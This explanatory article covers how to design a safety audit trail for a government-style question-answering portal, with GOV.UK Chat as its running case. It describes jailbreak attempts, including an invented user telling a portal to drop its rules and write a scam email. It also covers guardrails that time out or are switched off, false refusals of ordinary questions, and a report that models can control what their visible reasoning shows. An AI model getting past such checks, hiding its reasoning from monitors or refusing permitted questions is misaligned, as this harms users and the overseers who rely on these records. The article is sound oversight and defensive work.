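# Safety logs and red-team findings as an audit trail for a deployed question-answering portal

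## What is a safety audit trail, and why does a question-answering portal need one?

A question-answering portal uses a large language model, a program that generates text, to answer people's questions from a chosen set of documents. A council might run one to answer residents' questions about its housing rules, or a hospital might run one to answer staff questions about its procedures. These portals usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in the documents and the model then writes an answer from them.

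A safety audit trail is a time-ordered, protected record of events and decisions from which a reviewer can reconstruct what a question-answering portal did. It covers live use, in which someone may receive a wrong or harmful answer, and red-teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses by trying to make the system fail.

The best documented public example of a portal is GOV.UK Chat, which uses the guidance on the British government's website to answer questions. The Government Digital Service (GDS) runs it inside the GOV.UK phone app. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the service opened to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. In those first weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions.

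### The path of one question

GDS has described the system in several documents that cover different versions. The fullest is *DSIT*, a transparency record of 7 October 2025 named after GDS's parent department. It covers a four-week test in the app with up to 2,000 users, for which GDS used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4. *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, a post by GDS's data scientists from 15 May 2026, also concerns the version in the 2025 app test. The developers' page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* is from 22 April 2026, after the service had opened. Together, the documents give a good picture of how the service worked between late 2025 and spring 2026, though not a specification of any single release.

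One of GDS's sample questions is "How do I apply for a UTR?" (a UTR is a personal tax reference number). The user types the question into the app, which sends it to Chat's servers. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the system also uses earlier messages as context for new ones. A follow-up such as "and if I live abroad?" therefore means little to a reviewer who has only that line.

The system first checks each question for personal data. It compares the text with patterns typical of phone numbers, email addresses and payment cards (sixteen digits in a row count as a card number). If it finds a match, it rejects the question and tells the user why. According to GDS, only questions that pass this check go into the database, so the audit trail needs a separate entry for each rejection, without the offending text.

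The UTR question passes a guardrail, which is an automatic check on a question before the model answers or on an answer before the user sees it. The input guardrail here is a separate call to a language model, which returns "pass" or "fail" depending on whether it detects a jailbreak attempt, where the user tries to trick the system into producing output outside its intended use.

The next step is routing, in which a language model sorts the question by intent and picks a response strategy from a fixed set, so that a greeting, a request for personal advice and a real question about guidance are each treated differently. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes another strategy, added after the web pilot, in which Chat asks the user to clarify an ambiguous question. Some exchanges therefore end at this step, before the system has consulted any documents.

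For a real question, the system searches an index of chunks, which are passages from source documents. GDS starts from more than 700,000 pages, filters out document types that are likely to contain personal data or do not suit a chatbot, and keeps about 100,000. Software splits these pages along their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks. An embedding model, Amazon's Titan, turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the index returns the chunks whose numbers are closest. A re-ranking step then favours document types that GDS has weighted more heavily. The index changes whenever a department publishes or updates a page, so a reviewer who repeats the UTR question a month later may be searching different guidance.

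Claude then receives the selected chunks, each with its page description and headings, along with instructions to answer only from those chunks and cite the ones it uses. If the guidance doesn't fully answer the question, Claude may write a partial answer.

The draft still has to pass an output guardrail, a further model call that checks it against a numbered list of things GDS wants to keep out of answers. The checker returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules the draft broke, such as "3, 4". Users see only drafts that pass, with links to the source pages. *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024), the design for the first public pilot, put users' feedback on answers in the same database as the questions and answers. That design still relied on OpenAI's models. In the later version, automated monitoring also flags possible safety and quality problems for a person to review.

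According to these descriptions, one plain question triggers at least four language model calls (jailbreak check, routing, answer, output check) and one embedding model call, but the user sees the output of only one of these calls.

GDS plans to change this sequence by March 2027. It plans to introduce agentic loops, in which the model takes several steps of its own towards an answer, and to stream answers, so that users start reading before the model has finished writing. GDS acknowledged in March 2026 that streaming means redesigning some of the guardrails. At present, the output check finishes before the user sees any of the answer. With streaming, a user might read a sentence that a check then rejects, so the record would have to keep the text shown separate from the text approved.

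### Why the answer alone is not enough

A trace is the set of linked records of every step the system took to answer one question. An invented example shows the drawback of keeping only the question and the answer, even though that could be much easier for the operator. A council's portal tells a resident that applications for a heating grant close on 31 March, when the real deadline was 31 January.

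The council's own page may have been out of date, in which case the search, the model and the checks all worked and the page editor made the error. Or the page may have been right, but the search returned a chunk about last year's grant. Or the model may have received the right chunk and written the wrong month. If the portal has an output guardrail that compares dates in the answer with dates in the chunks, that guardrail must also have failed in this third case. It may have timed out, and the portal displayed the draft anyway. The guardrail could not have caught the outdated page or the wrong chunk, because in both cases the answer matches the text the model was given. The resident reads the same sentence in all these cases, though each needs a different repair.

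Real systems produce such look-alikes. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like those companies use and asked it questions about financial, legal and medical documents. In three of their court examples, the answer leaves out one defendant's prison term. In one, the search never found the passage containing the term. In another, the search found the passage, but the re-ranking step placed it below the cut-off, so the model never received it. In the third, the researchers attributed the omission to the model, which had confused the facts about two defendants.

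The researchers manually sorted 377 confirmed errors by the earliest stage at fault. Retrieval accounted for 161, generation for 93, the splitting of documents into chunks for 77 and re-ranking for 46, so about three quarters of the errors began before the model wrote anything. I would not apply these proportions to GOV.UK Chat, because they come from one pipeline that nobody had tuned closely to its documents, and the study left out faulty source pages and deliberate attacks, both of which the operators of a public portal have to expect. The diagnosis was still useful. When the researchers changed how the software split documents and passed more chunks to the model, errors on the English questions fell from 832 to 534.

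Identifying the stage at fault requires intermediate records, but it is difficult even with them. An automatic classifier that had these records agreed with the human labels on the stage at fault only 57.8% of the time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends storing the inputs and outputs of each component, including filters and the code that parses text, so that investigators can assess what each contributed.

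### From traces to an audit trail

A trace concerns one question, but reviewers also need to identify occurrences that matter for safety, some of which involve no question. A safety event is a recorded occurrence that signals actual or possible harm, or a change or failure in a safeguard. Examples include a failed jailbreak check and an engineer switching off a guardrail.

A finding is a reviewed record of one weakness, with its evidence, severity, owner and status. If someone examines the evidence and concludes that a certain phrasing regularly gets past the input check, that conclusion is a finding, while a single blocked attack is an event.

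Red-team testing of GOV.UK Chat led its developers to add a check on finished answers. *Output guardrails* (2024), a design decision of 9 July 2024, records that the testing had exposed problems they did not think they could solve by rewording the model's instructions. They considered a separate model call for each rule, which would have been more transparent, but chose one call for all the rules because it was faster and cheaper. They also noted that the check might block good answers and that they would have to watch for this. Somebody who investigates a wrongly blocked answer two years later will want both this record and the trace.

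An audit trail collects such traces, events, findings and decisions in one ordered, protected record. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) place particular emphasis on recording decisions, including approvals, waivers and the reasons for them, alongside the technical data. They imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that later proves unsuitable. Months afterwards, the bank's investigators need to know which model version was live in that channel, which prompts and settings were active, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and emails. A release identifier, which is a label for the exact combination of model, prompts, document index, guardrails and settings in use, would let the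 investigators link the complaint to all of this information.

### How it differs from other records

Most operators already keep some records, but these can't serve as a safety audit trail because each is kept to answer a different question, as the heating-grant case shows.

| Record | A question it can settle |
|---|---|
| Debugging log | Which piece of code timed out at 14:02? |
| Performance dashboard | Have guardrail time-outs become more common this week? |
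| One-off evaluation report | How often did the version tested in May get deadlines right on the test questions? |
| Public incident database | Have other organisations' portals given out wrong deadlines? |
| Audit trail | What did this resident read, how did it come about, and who had approved the version in use? |

A safety audit trail most resembles a debugging log. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a log entry as something a developer reads during an incident, loosely structured and with no guarantee of completeness. It describes an audit record as complete, fixed in structure, able to reveal tampering and usable even when part of the information is missing. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds rules on how long to keep the record, who may see it and who answers for it. Both papers propose designs for AI agents,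 and neither tests the distinction on a portal. It still holds there, because a missing entry in an audit trail looks the same as an event that never happened, whereas a developer can drop half the debugging entries to save space and lose little.

In 2024 the developers of GOV.UK Chat decided to export data from the application both for analysis and, as *Pilot Technical Architecture* puts it, "in case of any liability issues". The rules governing such an export make it an audit trail.

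Dashboards and evaluation reports give aggregate results. For example, the tool *govuk-chat-evaluation* feeds prepared inputs to one component of GOV.UK Chat and compares the output with what the testers expected. This can show developers whether a new router is better than the old one, but not what a particular user received on a particular day.

A public incident database gathers reports from many organisations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes the study of one incident, which reconstructs what happened and why, from the study of many, which needs shared categories and can show trends. It also warns that collecting reports does not in itself reduce risk. An operator without an audit trail can report little to such a database beyond the complaint itself.

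### Who uses the trail

The operator usually consults the trail in a hurry, to answer a question like "Since which release has this been happening?" and decide what to roll back. The manual *Support GOV.UK Chat* notes that the team running the service has an administrative website for observing how people use it, and GDS logs all access to that site.

A safety reviewer has more time and a narrower task, which is to check whether the guardrail did what it should have done in a particular conversation. This requires both the text the guardrail received and its verdict.

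The red team starts instead with an attack that has worked in testing. GOV.UK Chat's testers, who have included the government's AI Security Institute and its Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, would use the trail to check whether anybody has used that attack on the live service.

An outside auditor did not witness the events under review and has no reason to take the operator's word for them. Some of the auditor's questions are about people, such as who approved a release and what they knew at the time. For that reason, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* treats human decisions as evidence, so the record should include who made each decision, when, with what authority and on what information.

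An affected user wants to know what the service told them and whether it was wrong, but may be the person least able to find out. Users who clear a chat in the app lose access to the earlier questions and answers, although GDS keeps them on its servers for a time. Under GDS's privacy notice for the app test, *GOV.UK Chat* (7 October 2025), users can request a copy of their personal data and complain to the Information Commissioner, the independent data protection regulator. A user who has cleared the chat would rely on the operator's copy to support the complaint.

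## Which events should be marked as safety events?

GOV.UK Chat handled more than 15,000 questions in its first seven weeks in the app, far more than a safety reviewer could read closely. Marking some traces as safety events helps reviewers find the ones they need to read. Each mark has to specify the kind of event, because a blocked attack and a wrong answer about tax need different work from different people.

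The table lists eight types of event. This is a working classification, not a published standard. The examples are invented and concern the council portal with the heating grant.

| Type of event | Invented example | Who or what notices it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attack | A user tells the portal to drop its rules and write a scam email, and the input guardrail stops the question | Guardrail |
| Harmful answer shown | The portal tells a tenant facing eviction to ignore a court letter | User or reviewer |
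| Personal data detected | A resident types a card number into a question about council tax | Pattern check or guardrail |
| Answer unsupported by its sources | The answer gives a deadline that appears in none of the retrieved chunks | Automatic comparison or reviewer |
| False refusal | A resident asks how to kill rats in a shed, and the portal declines because of the word "kill" | User or reviewer |
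| User complaint | A resident writes that she missed the grant because of the portal's answer | User |
| Guardrail error or timeout | The output guardrail returns nothing within its time limit | The portal's software |
| Change to a safeguard | An engineer switches off the date check on a Friday evening | Configuration system |

One trace can carry several marks. For example, a reviewer who follows up the complaint about the missed grant may well add "answer unsupported by its sources" to the same trace. A person usually has to spot harmful answers and false refusals, because they occur when the software misjudges the text. An operator who marks only what the software flags will therefore find few of either in the log.

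When personal data is marked as a safety event, the mark should include the stage at which the data was found. GOV.UK Chat's pattern check stops a question that contains a card number. GDS warns in the service's terms and conditions that the system will process any personal data the filter misses. GDS expects the output guardrail to "very likely" catch personal data in a draft answer. The stage matters because data caught that late is already in the operator's database, while a rejected question means the safeguard worked. People do volunteer such details. Under GDS's launch announcement, a commenter with a visa problem appears to have given a passport number, and the published comment has empty brackets in its place.

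GDS assesses groundedness (whether the answer strictly follows the retrieved content) separately from factual accuracy. An unsupported answer can still be correct, as when the model adds a true fact that none of its retrieved chunks contain. The model can also give a grounded but inaccurate answer by repeating an outdated page.

Omissions are harder to classify. The consumer organisation Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income. The answer gave the correct thresholds and deadline but did not mention that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and their actual expenses. A sensible rule is to mark an omission as a safety event only if a reader could be harmed by acting on the answer, as a landlord might be here, and to treat other omissions as quality problems.

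Refusals need a similar judgement. The service is right to decline "Who will win the World Cup?", so declining it is not a safety event. GDS reports that the service answers 88% of in-scope questions. The other 12% are probably not all false refusals, since some questions are too ambiguous to answer without clarification.

Changes to safeguards should be marked even when no safeguard is switched off. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists unsafe policy changes among the things an insider with privileged access could do, and recommends approval procedures and audit logs against them. Well-meant changes belong in the log too, because a stricter guardrail may block more legitimate questions. Where a guardrail is a call to a language model, as in GOV.UK Chat, replacing the model changes the guardrail even if its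 instructions stay the same.

### How GOV.UK Chat's guardrails return their verdicts

The input guardrail returns only a pass or a fail. A reviewer who sees a fail knows that the model classified the question as a jailbreak attempt, but not what kind of attack it was or whether it was a borderline case.

The output guardrail also identifies which rules a draft triggers. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, it returns "False | None" if the draft is acceptable, and "True" followed by "3, 4" if the draft triggers rules 3 and 4. "True" means the draft failed the check, which is easy to misread in a spreadsheet. Software then converts the rule numbers into names. The developers' page mentions personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of content the check should block, but the numbered list is in a private repository. GDS also keeps the guardrail prompts private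 because its jailbreak testing showed that they would give an attacker a significant advantage.

The log should record each rule's name, or its number together with the version of the list, because a rule's number can change over time. If developers inserted a new rule near the top of the list, the later numbers would shift, and a reviewer who counted every "3" over a year would be combining entries for two different rules. Reviewers also should not read the numbers as a ranking, since *Output guardrails* leaves any order or hierarchy among the rules for later investigation.

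A developer can investigate a puzzling verdict by pasting the guardrail's prompts into Anthropic's online workbench, running them again and asking the model for its reasoning. This helps with debugging but is weak evidence about the original decision, because the model writes the explanation afterwards and may return a different verdict on the second run. Reviewers can rely on a reason only if the guardrail produces it when it makes the decision and the portal stores it.

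Neither format has a value for a check that never finished. The application has to record that outcome itself.

### Why the log needs passes and errors as well as blocks

Suppose a portal drafts 1,000 answers on Monday, and its output guardrail checks them all and blocks 20. On Tuesday the portal drafts another 1,000, but the guardrail passes 196, blocks 4 and times out on 800. It blocks 2% of the drafts it checks on both days, but four fifths of Tuesday's drafts have no completed check. Anyone who has only the list of blocks will miss the timeouts and think Tuesday was quiet.

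GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts in the two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, in which users asked 23,838 and 2,670 questions. If each attempt was one question, that is 1.9% of the total. GDS reports that its guardrails prevented every attempt, but does not explain how it identified them. If it counted only the questions that the guardrails rejected, the count would leave out any attack they let through. Reviewers can look for missed attacks only if the log also includes the questions that passed.

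Filter errors can be nearly invisible in commercial products. According to Microsoft's documentation, if its content filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The response carries the ordinary success code, and the only warning is an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". When all the text passes the filter, the response may contain no filtering details. A portal that stores only the success code and the answer would therefore record checked and unchecked answers in the same way.

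A safeguard fails open if an answer goes through when the safeguard breaks, and fails closed if the answer is withheld. GOV.UK Chat shows users only drafts that have passed its checks, so a timeout during a check should fail closed. This protects users from unchecked answers but may leave a legitimate question unanswered, so the log needs to record both the error and what the portal did about it.

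Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a guardrail service that provides most of the counts an operator needs. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists separate totals for requests, interventions and errors. It also lists throttled requests, which the system turns away because of load and doesn't count as requests or errors. If throttling had caused the 800 missing checks on the invented Tuesday, the main figures would be 200 requests, 4 interventions and no errors. An operator would find the problem only by looking at the throttling count or by comparing the 200 checks with the 1,000 drafts.

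### Why one "unsafe" label is not enough

A single field that reads "safe" or "unsafe" mixes up what someone attempted, what the guardrail did, what the user saw and what harm followed. These can differ widely, as four cases show.

| Case | Attempt | Guardrail verdict | What the user saw | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked jailbreak | Attack | Fail | A refusal | None known |
| Successful jailbreak | Attack | Pass | The forbidden text | Depends on its use |
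| Blocked inheritance-tax question | Ordinary question | Fail on one try | Refusals | Lost time, perhaps a worse decision |
| Wrong answer about a gifted house | Ordinary question | Pass | A confident error | A possible tax bill |

The 508 attempts in the pilots belong in the first row, if GDS's account of them is right. As for successful jailbreaks, GDS acknowledged in November 2024 that its team had encountered some in internal testing. It argued that ordinary users were highly unlikely to see such output, because someone has to force the system to produce it. The person reading the text is then the one who wanted it, so any harm is more likely to fall on others, such as people who receive a scam email written by the portal.

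A writer at Which? asked how to reduce the inheritance tax on an estate. The service first replied that it could not give advice or could not answer. On the third attempt, it said that the response did not meet the content guidelines. The early replies look like the router's handling of requests for advice, and the later one looks like the output guardrail rejecting a finished draft. The traces would show whether this is right, but the user can tell only that the service won't help.

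Whether this was a false refusal is open to argument. GDS designed the service not to give financial advice, and a question about reducing a tax bill comes close to asking for it. But a list of the published exemptions would answer the question without giving advice. Software can record that the portal refused, but a person should decide whether the refusal was false and note why.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people on low incomes, tested the service in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the group asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The service replied that no tax would be due. The law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax. If the service worked as GDS describes, the output guardrail had passed this answer. Nobody lost money, since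 the question came from testers, but a real owner about to give away a house would have left much the same record in the logs.

If the operator filled the single field from the guardrails' verdicts, the field would read "unsafe" for the blocked jailbreak and the inheritance-tax question, and "safe" for the successful jailbreak and the wrong answer about the house. A search for unsafe traces would then miss both cases in which the user received potentially harmful text.

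A guardrail can also detect harmful content and still let the user see it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a test mode in which the guardrail reports what it finds but takes no action. One sample result lists violence with "detected: true" and "action: NONE". A reviewer who saw only the detection would wrongly conclude that the guardrail had blocked the text.

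When answers are streamed, the filter's verdict may not match what the user saw, even with blocking on. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes an option that sends text to the user immediately while the filter runs in parallel. The signal to stop can arrive up to about 1,000 characters after the offending passage, so the user may already have read it. The right mark for such an event is "harmful answer shown", even though the verdict is a block and the log may contain a refusal.

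The attempt is the most uncertain of the four. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define an attack as an intentional action, but a guardrail can judge intent only from the text of the conversation. A journalist, a teenager and a criminal may all type the same jailbreak. The log should therefore name the person or system that classified the attempt and let a reviewer record disagreement.

### How severe was the event?

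Some products already attach severity levels to text. Microsoft grades hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content as safe, low, medium or high. These levels are a poor guide to the severity of an event because they describe content. LITRG's wrong answer about the house would presumably be graded "safe", since it involves none of the four categories. The portal might block a violent question before anybody came to harm, and the question might still be graded "high".

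The proposed scale below grades events first by whether the portal displayed a harmful answer or withheld a useful one. An event is then graded as more serious if the loss is hard to reverse, the user is vulnerable, or the fault reached many people.

| Level | Criteria | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | The user received nothing harmful and missed nothing they needed | The portal blocks a request for a scam email |
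| 2. Moderate | The portal displayed a harmful answer or refused a legitimate question, but the user can easily put things right | The portal gives the wrong opening hours for the housing office |
| 3. Serious | As level 2, with one of the three aggravating factors | A resident misses the only deadline for a grant |
| 4. Critical | As level 2, with two or more of the factors | For a week, the portal tells tenants facing eviction to ignore court letters |

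If nobody can establish whether the portal displayed an answer, whoever grades the event should assume that it did. The scale includes refusals because blocking a question about emergency housing may hurt someone even though the portal displayed no harmful text.

Reach means the number of people who received the faulty answer or others like it, not the number who could have. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, reported that the app had 563,000 registered users in May 2026, while GDS had counted just over 7,800 users of Chat a few days earlier. The estimate of reach is likely to grow during an investigation. A wrong answer may seem to affect only one person until a reviewer finds that it came from a chunk the system also retrieved for 200 others, so the log should keep the first grade alongside any later one.

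A failure that is tolerable in a trial may be serious after launch. In July 2024, the developers of GOV.UK Chat accepted the risk, in *Output guardrails*, that the new check might let some inappropriate messages through, because the pilot was closed. That reasoning no longer applies now that the service is open to the public.

How reversible a mistake is depends on who bears its consequences. Which? points out that taxpayers who act on a wrong answer from the service still owe the tax and may face a penalty. In narrow circumstances, taxpayers can hold the tax authority to its own incorrect advice, but Which? thinks this defence is unlikely to succeed when the app keeps telling users to check the official guidance. A warning beside the answer therefore doesn't justify lowering the grade.

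Two of LITRG's examples would get different levels on this scale. Giving away a house is hard to undo, so the answer about the sister would be level 3 if an owner had relied on it. The group also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to give back their winter fuel payment. The service answered "No", although other income could push the person over the £35,000 threshold. But it then suggested checking total income, and less money is at stake, so level 2 seems right. A reviewer who thought the user was in financial difficulty might choose level 3.

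Vulnerability is the hardest factor to judge, because a portal usually has little information about the person asking. The question may contain a clue, such as a mention of an eviction notice or a recent bereavement. Its subject can also help. GDS found that demand after the soft launch was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits. An operator could review errors about benefits more urgently than errors about driving.

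Some safety events are not tied to a particular user. If a guardrail fails for an hour, the operator can set a provisional level based on how many answers went out unchecked and what they were about, then revise it after reviewers have read them. This level does not determine whether the operator has to report anything, because legal definitions of a "serious incident" are a separate test.

### Why recording and alerting need different thresholds

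A broad definition of a safety event could give reviewers more than they can read, which is a serious objection for GOV.UK Chat. GDS reports 90% accuracy, and if that figure and the 88% answer rate held for the first 15,000 questions in the app, about 1,300 answers were inaccurate, or 27 a day. If a tenth of the app's registered users asked one question each day, there would be nearly 5,000 inaccurate answers a day. GDS notes that an inaccurate answer often covers only part of the question, so most of these might deserve no more than level 2. But somebody would still have to read them all to find the few that deserve level 3.

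The usual reply is that an operator can record an event without alerting anyone, and commercial tools already make this possible. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* explains that the system can return results even for severity levels the operator has chosen not to block. Elastic's security rule *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* searches the log for model calls made without a guardrail, but flags a user only after more than five such calls.

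That rule can also miss serious events because it relies on a count. Five unprotected calls produce no alert, even though one of them might have led to a level 4 event. Counts work better for blocked attacks, where one attempt means little but a sudden burst may be part of a campaign. A disabled guardrail or a credible report of serious harm should trigger an alert the first time it occurs. Unsupported answers and possible false refusals can wait in a queue, from which reviewers take the most severe cases and a random sample of the rest.

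GOV.UK Chat had two tiers of alert in October 2024. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Alerts*, a high rate of server errors triggered an alert through PagerDuty, a service that calls out engineers on duty, while seven less urgent warnings went to the team's Slack channel. All the alerts were technical, though the page is marked as possibly out of date. The team also has a private code repository, *govuk-chat-monitoring*, for identifying unintended responses, and the team's live monitoring now covers safety too.

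Technical alerts can also matter for safety. Two of the Slack warnings fired when the service had used more than 80% of OpenAI's per-minute limits, one for requests and the other for tokens (units of text). In the 2024 design, the output guardrail also called an OpenAI model, so reaching either limit might have stopped the safety check as well as the answers.

The developers excluded one error code from the PagerDuty alert because the service returns it when the team has deliberately switched Chat off, and no engineer needs to be woken for that. The audit trail should still record the shutdown as a change to a safeguard. It should also record any later change to the alert thresholds, since raising one can hide a problem as effectively as turning off a guardrail.

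## What must the record of one answer contain?

In an invented example, a user tells a benefits portal on 3 March that the department stopped their housing payment the day before, and asks how long they have to appeal. The portal answers that they have three months. The department had cut the limit to one month on 1 March and changed its web page the same day. The user appeals on 7 April, and the department rejects the appeal as late.

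Anyone investigating the complaint will depend on what the portal recorded at the time. The table shows a full record of the answer in nine groups of fields, along with a question that each group could later help to answer. The record includes hashes, which are short codes computed from data. If the data changes, so does its hash. The hashes shown here are invented and shortened.

| Group | Invented record | Later question |
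|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and times | Trace 7f3a, conversation c-5512, answer a-90418; question received 3 March, 10:14:07; answer sent 10:14:13 | Which answer is the complaint about? |
| Release identifier | bp-41/2207 (release 41, index state 2207 of 3 March, 02:10) | What exactly was running? |
| Question and conversation | Earlier message: "You stopped my housing payment yesterday." Question: "How long do I have to appeal?" Search text: "time limit to appeal a decision to stop housing payment" | Did the portal search for what the user meant? |
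| Retrieved chunks | Rank 1: "Appeal a decision", section "Time limits", hash 9c41e7, sent to the model. Rank 2: same page, section "How to appeal", hash 03d5b2, sent to the model. Rank 3: "Ask for a review", hash e86f10, below the cut-off | What text did the model receive? |
| Model settings | Requested: exampleai-large. Responded: exampleai-large-2026-01-15. Temperature 0, limit 600 tokens, finish reason "stop" | Had the supplier changed the model? Did the answer hit the length limit? |
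| Answer and citations | "You can appeal within three months of the date on your decision letter." Cites the chunk at rank 1 | Does the cited passage support the claim? |
| Guardrail verdicts | Personal data: pass. Jailbreak: pass. Output rules (list version 12), including support in the chunks: pass | Which safeguards ran, and with what result? |
| What the user saw | The draft, unchanged, with a link to "Appeal a decision"; the app confirmed display at 10:14:14 | What did the user read? |
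| Feedback | None on the day. New entry on 9 April: complaint about the rejected appeal | Did anyone report a problem? |

### How the hash reveals the stale index

A reviewer who opens the cited page in April sees a limit of one month. If the portal had kept only the answer and the page's address, the reviewer would naturally assume the model had got the number wrong, and developers might spend a week rewording its instructions.

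The hash rules this out. The reviewer computes the hash of each archived version of the "Time limits" section. The version from before 1 March gives 9c41e7, which matches the record, while the current version gives 52ba08. The model had therefore received the old text and repeated it correctly. The output guardrail passed the answer because it compared the answer with that same chunk.

The date of the index would have been misleading here. Index state 2207 dates from the early hours of 3 March, well after the page changed, but an update may cover only the pages that have changed, and it could miss one. *Pilot Technical Architecture* describes a 2024 design for GOV.UK Chat in which a program reads a queue of publishing changes and updates the search index to match. If a program like that lost one message, one page would stay old while the rest of the index was updated. A cache of earlier search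 results could leave the same hash in the record, so the reviewer should also look up the chunk in index state 2207 itself. If the old text is there too, the index is stale.

Nobody can turn a hash back into text, so the operator also has to keep the old wording. The operator can store each distinct chunk once, under its hash, and put only the hash in each answer's record. A search for 9c41e7 then finds every other answer for which the portal retrieved the old time limit.

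An extra space can change a hash, so two different hashes don't always mean different advice. A new version of the software that splits pages into chunks could change every hash in the index, even if nobody had edited a page. When hashes differ, the reviewer needs to compare the texts. The reviewer also has to split the archived pages with the version of the software that was in use on 3 March. If a portal adds page descriptions and headings to its chunks, as GOV.UK Chat does, the hash should cover them too.

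### What goes into each group

*govuk-chat*, the description of GOV.UK Chat's code, defines a conversation as a collection of questions and answers, and a source as a reference to a chunk that supported an answer. These terms would suit most portals. If each conversation, question, answer and source has its own identifier, a reviewer can trace a complaint to one answer in a long conversation.

The portal should record all times in one fixed time zone, because British clocks go forward between the invented answer and the complaint. It should also record when each step happened. An old chunk retrieved ten minutes after the page changed might be an ordinary delay, but one retrieved two days after the change is a fault.

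The release identifier in the invented record has two parts because a portal's components change at different rates. Engineers might deploy a new release every two weeks, while the index may change many times a day. The first part, "bp-41", identifies a fixed list of everything the engineers deployed: the code, the prompts, the model for each step, the guardrail rules, the page-splitting software and the settings. The second part, 2207, is a counter that goes up with every index update.

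It is easy to leave something off that list. GDS publishes most of GOV.UK Chat's code but keeps the prompts and some configuration, about 80 kilobytes, in a private package. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) acknowledges that the team needs a process to keep the two in sync. An identifier taken from the public code would cover the prompts only if that code specified an exact version of the private package. Otherwise, developers could reword a prompt and two different systems would have the same identifier.

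Software should compute the release identifier from the list, so that any change to the list automatically produces a new identifier. Switches that staff can flip between deployments, such as one that turns off a guardrail, must count as settings.

The record needs to include both the question the user typed and the text the portal searched for. "How long do I have to appeal?" does not mention housing, so the invented portal used the earlier message to write a fuller search text. If it had searched for the time limit on parking appeals instead, it would have retrieved the wrong chunks, and a reader could not tell why from the original question alone. LightOn's *Chat responses* describes such a record in Paradigm, a commercial product. It includes the original query, the rephrased question, the response and the chunks used.

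LightOn's record also has two scores for each chunk. One measures the chunk's similarity to the rephrased question, and the other comes from a language model that filters the chunks. Chunks below a threshold on the second score never reach the model that writes the answer. A portal should record these rejected chunks too, like the one at rank 3 in the appeal case. Without them, a reviewer can't tell whether the search missed the right passage or the filter removed it.

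The link between a chunk and its page can be lost before the chunk reaches the model. *Citations/sources and suggested replies via MCP shapes*, a proposal for the AI module of Drupal, a widely used website system, describes how the module joins the text of the retrieved chunks into one string, with lines of dashes between them. An assistant built on the module therefore can't show where an answer came from. A reviewer with a log of that string could read the passages but would have to guess which pages they came from.

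The record should contain both the model name that the application requested and the name returned with the response. In an example from Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an application requests "gpt-4o" and receives a response from "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The supplier may later point the general name at a newer version, and only the returned name would show the change. The record should also include the finish reason, which is easy to overlook. "Stop" normally means that the model completed its answer, while "length" means that it reached the output limit. An answer cut off at the limit may lose an exception in its last sentence, and without the finish reason, a reviewer could mistake the omission for a model error.

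The record should keep the model's draft even if a guardrail blocks it. Any reasoning the model writes out is useful evidence, since it may show which of two conflicting chunks the model preferred, but it isn't a full account. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

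The citation in the record has to lead to the text the model used, so it should point to the chunk as well as the page. The link under the invented answer opens the live page, so a user who followed it on 3 March would have read "one month" on the page and "three months" in the answer.

Each guardrail verdict should identify the exact text that the guardrail checked. A simple method is to store one hash of the draft that passed the output guardrail and another of the text that the portal sent to the app. If the hashes differ, the portal sent text that no guardrail had approved. The server can record only that it sent the answer, so the app has to confirm that it displayed the answer.

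Feedback often arrives long after the answer, as in the appeal case. The portal should add it as a new entry with the answer's identifier and leave the original record unchanged.

### Traces in OpenTelemetry's format

If an operator made up its own names for all these fields, the records would be hard to read with tools from different suppliers. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the data that software produces about its own operation. In April 2024 it formed a group to agree on field names for generative AI.

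An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans. A span is a timed record of one step, with a name, a start, an end and a list of attributes. All the spans in a trace share one trace identifier, and each span except the first also carries the identifier of its parent, the step that started it. Software can use these links to draw the trace as a tree. The invented answer might look like this:

```
answer question                            5.9 s
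├── personal data check
├── input guardrail: jailbreak             0.6 s
│   └── chat exampleai-small
├── routing and search text                0.7 s
│   └── chat exampleai-small
├── retrieval benefits-pages               0.3 s
│   └── embeddings exampleai-embed
├── re-ranking                             0.1 s
├── answer writing                         2.9 s
│   └── chat exampleai-large
└── output guardrail: rule list 12         1.2 s
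    └── chat exampleai-small
```

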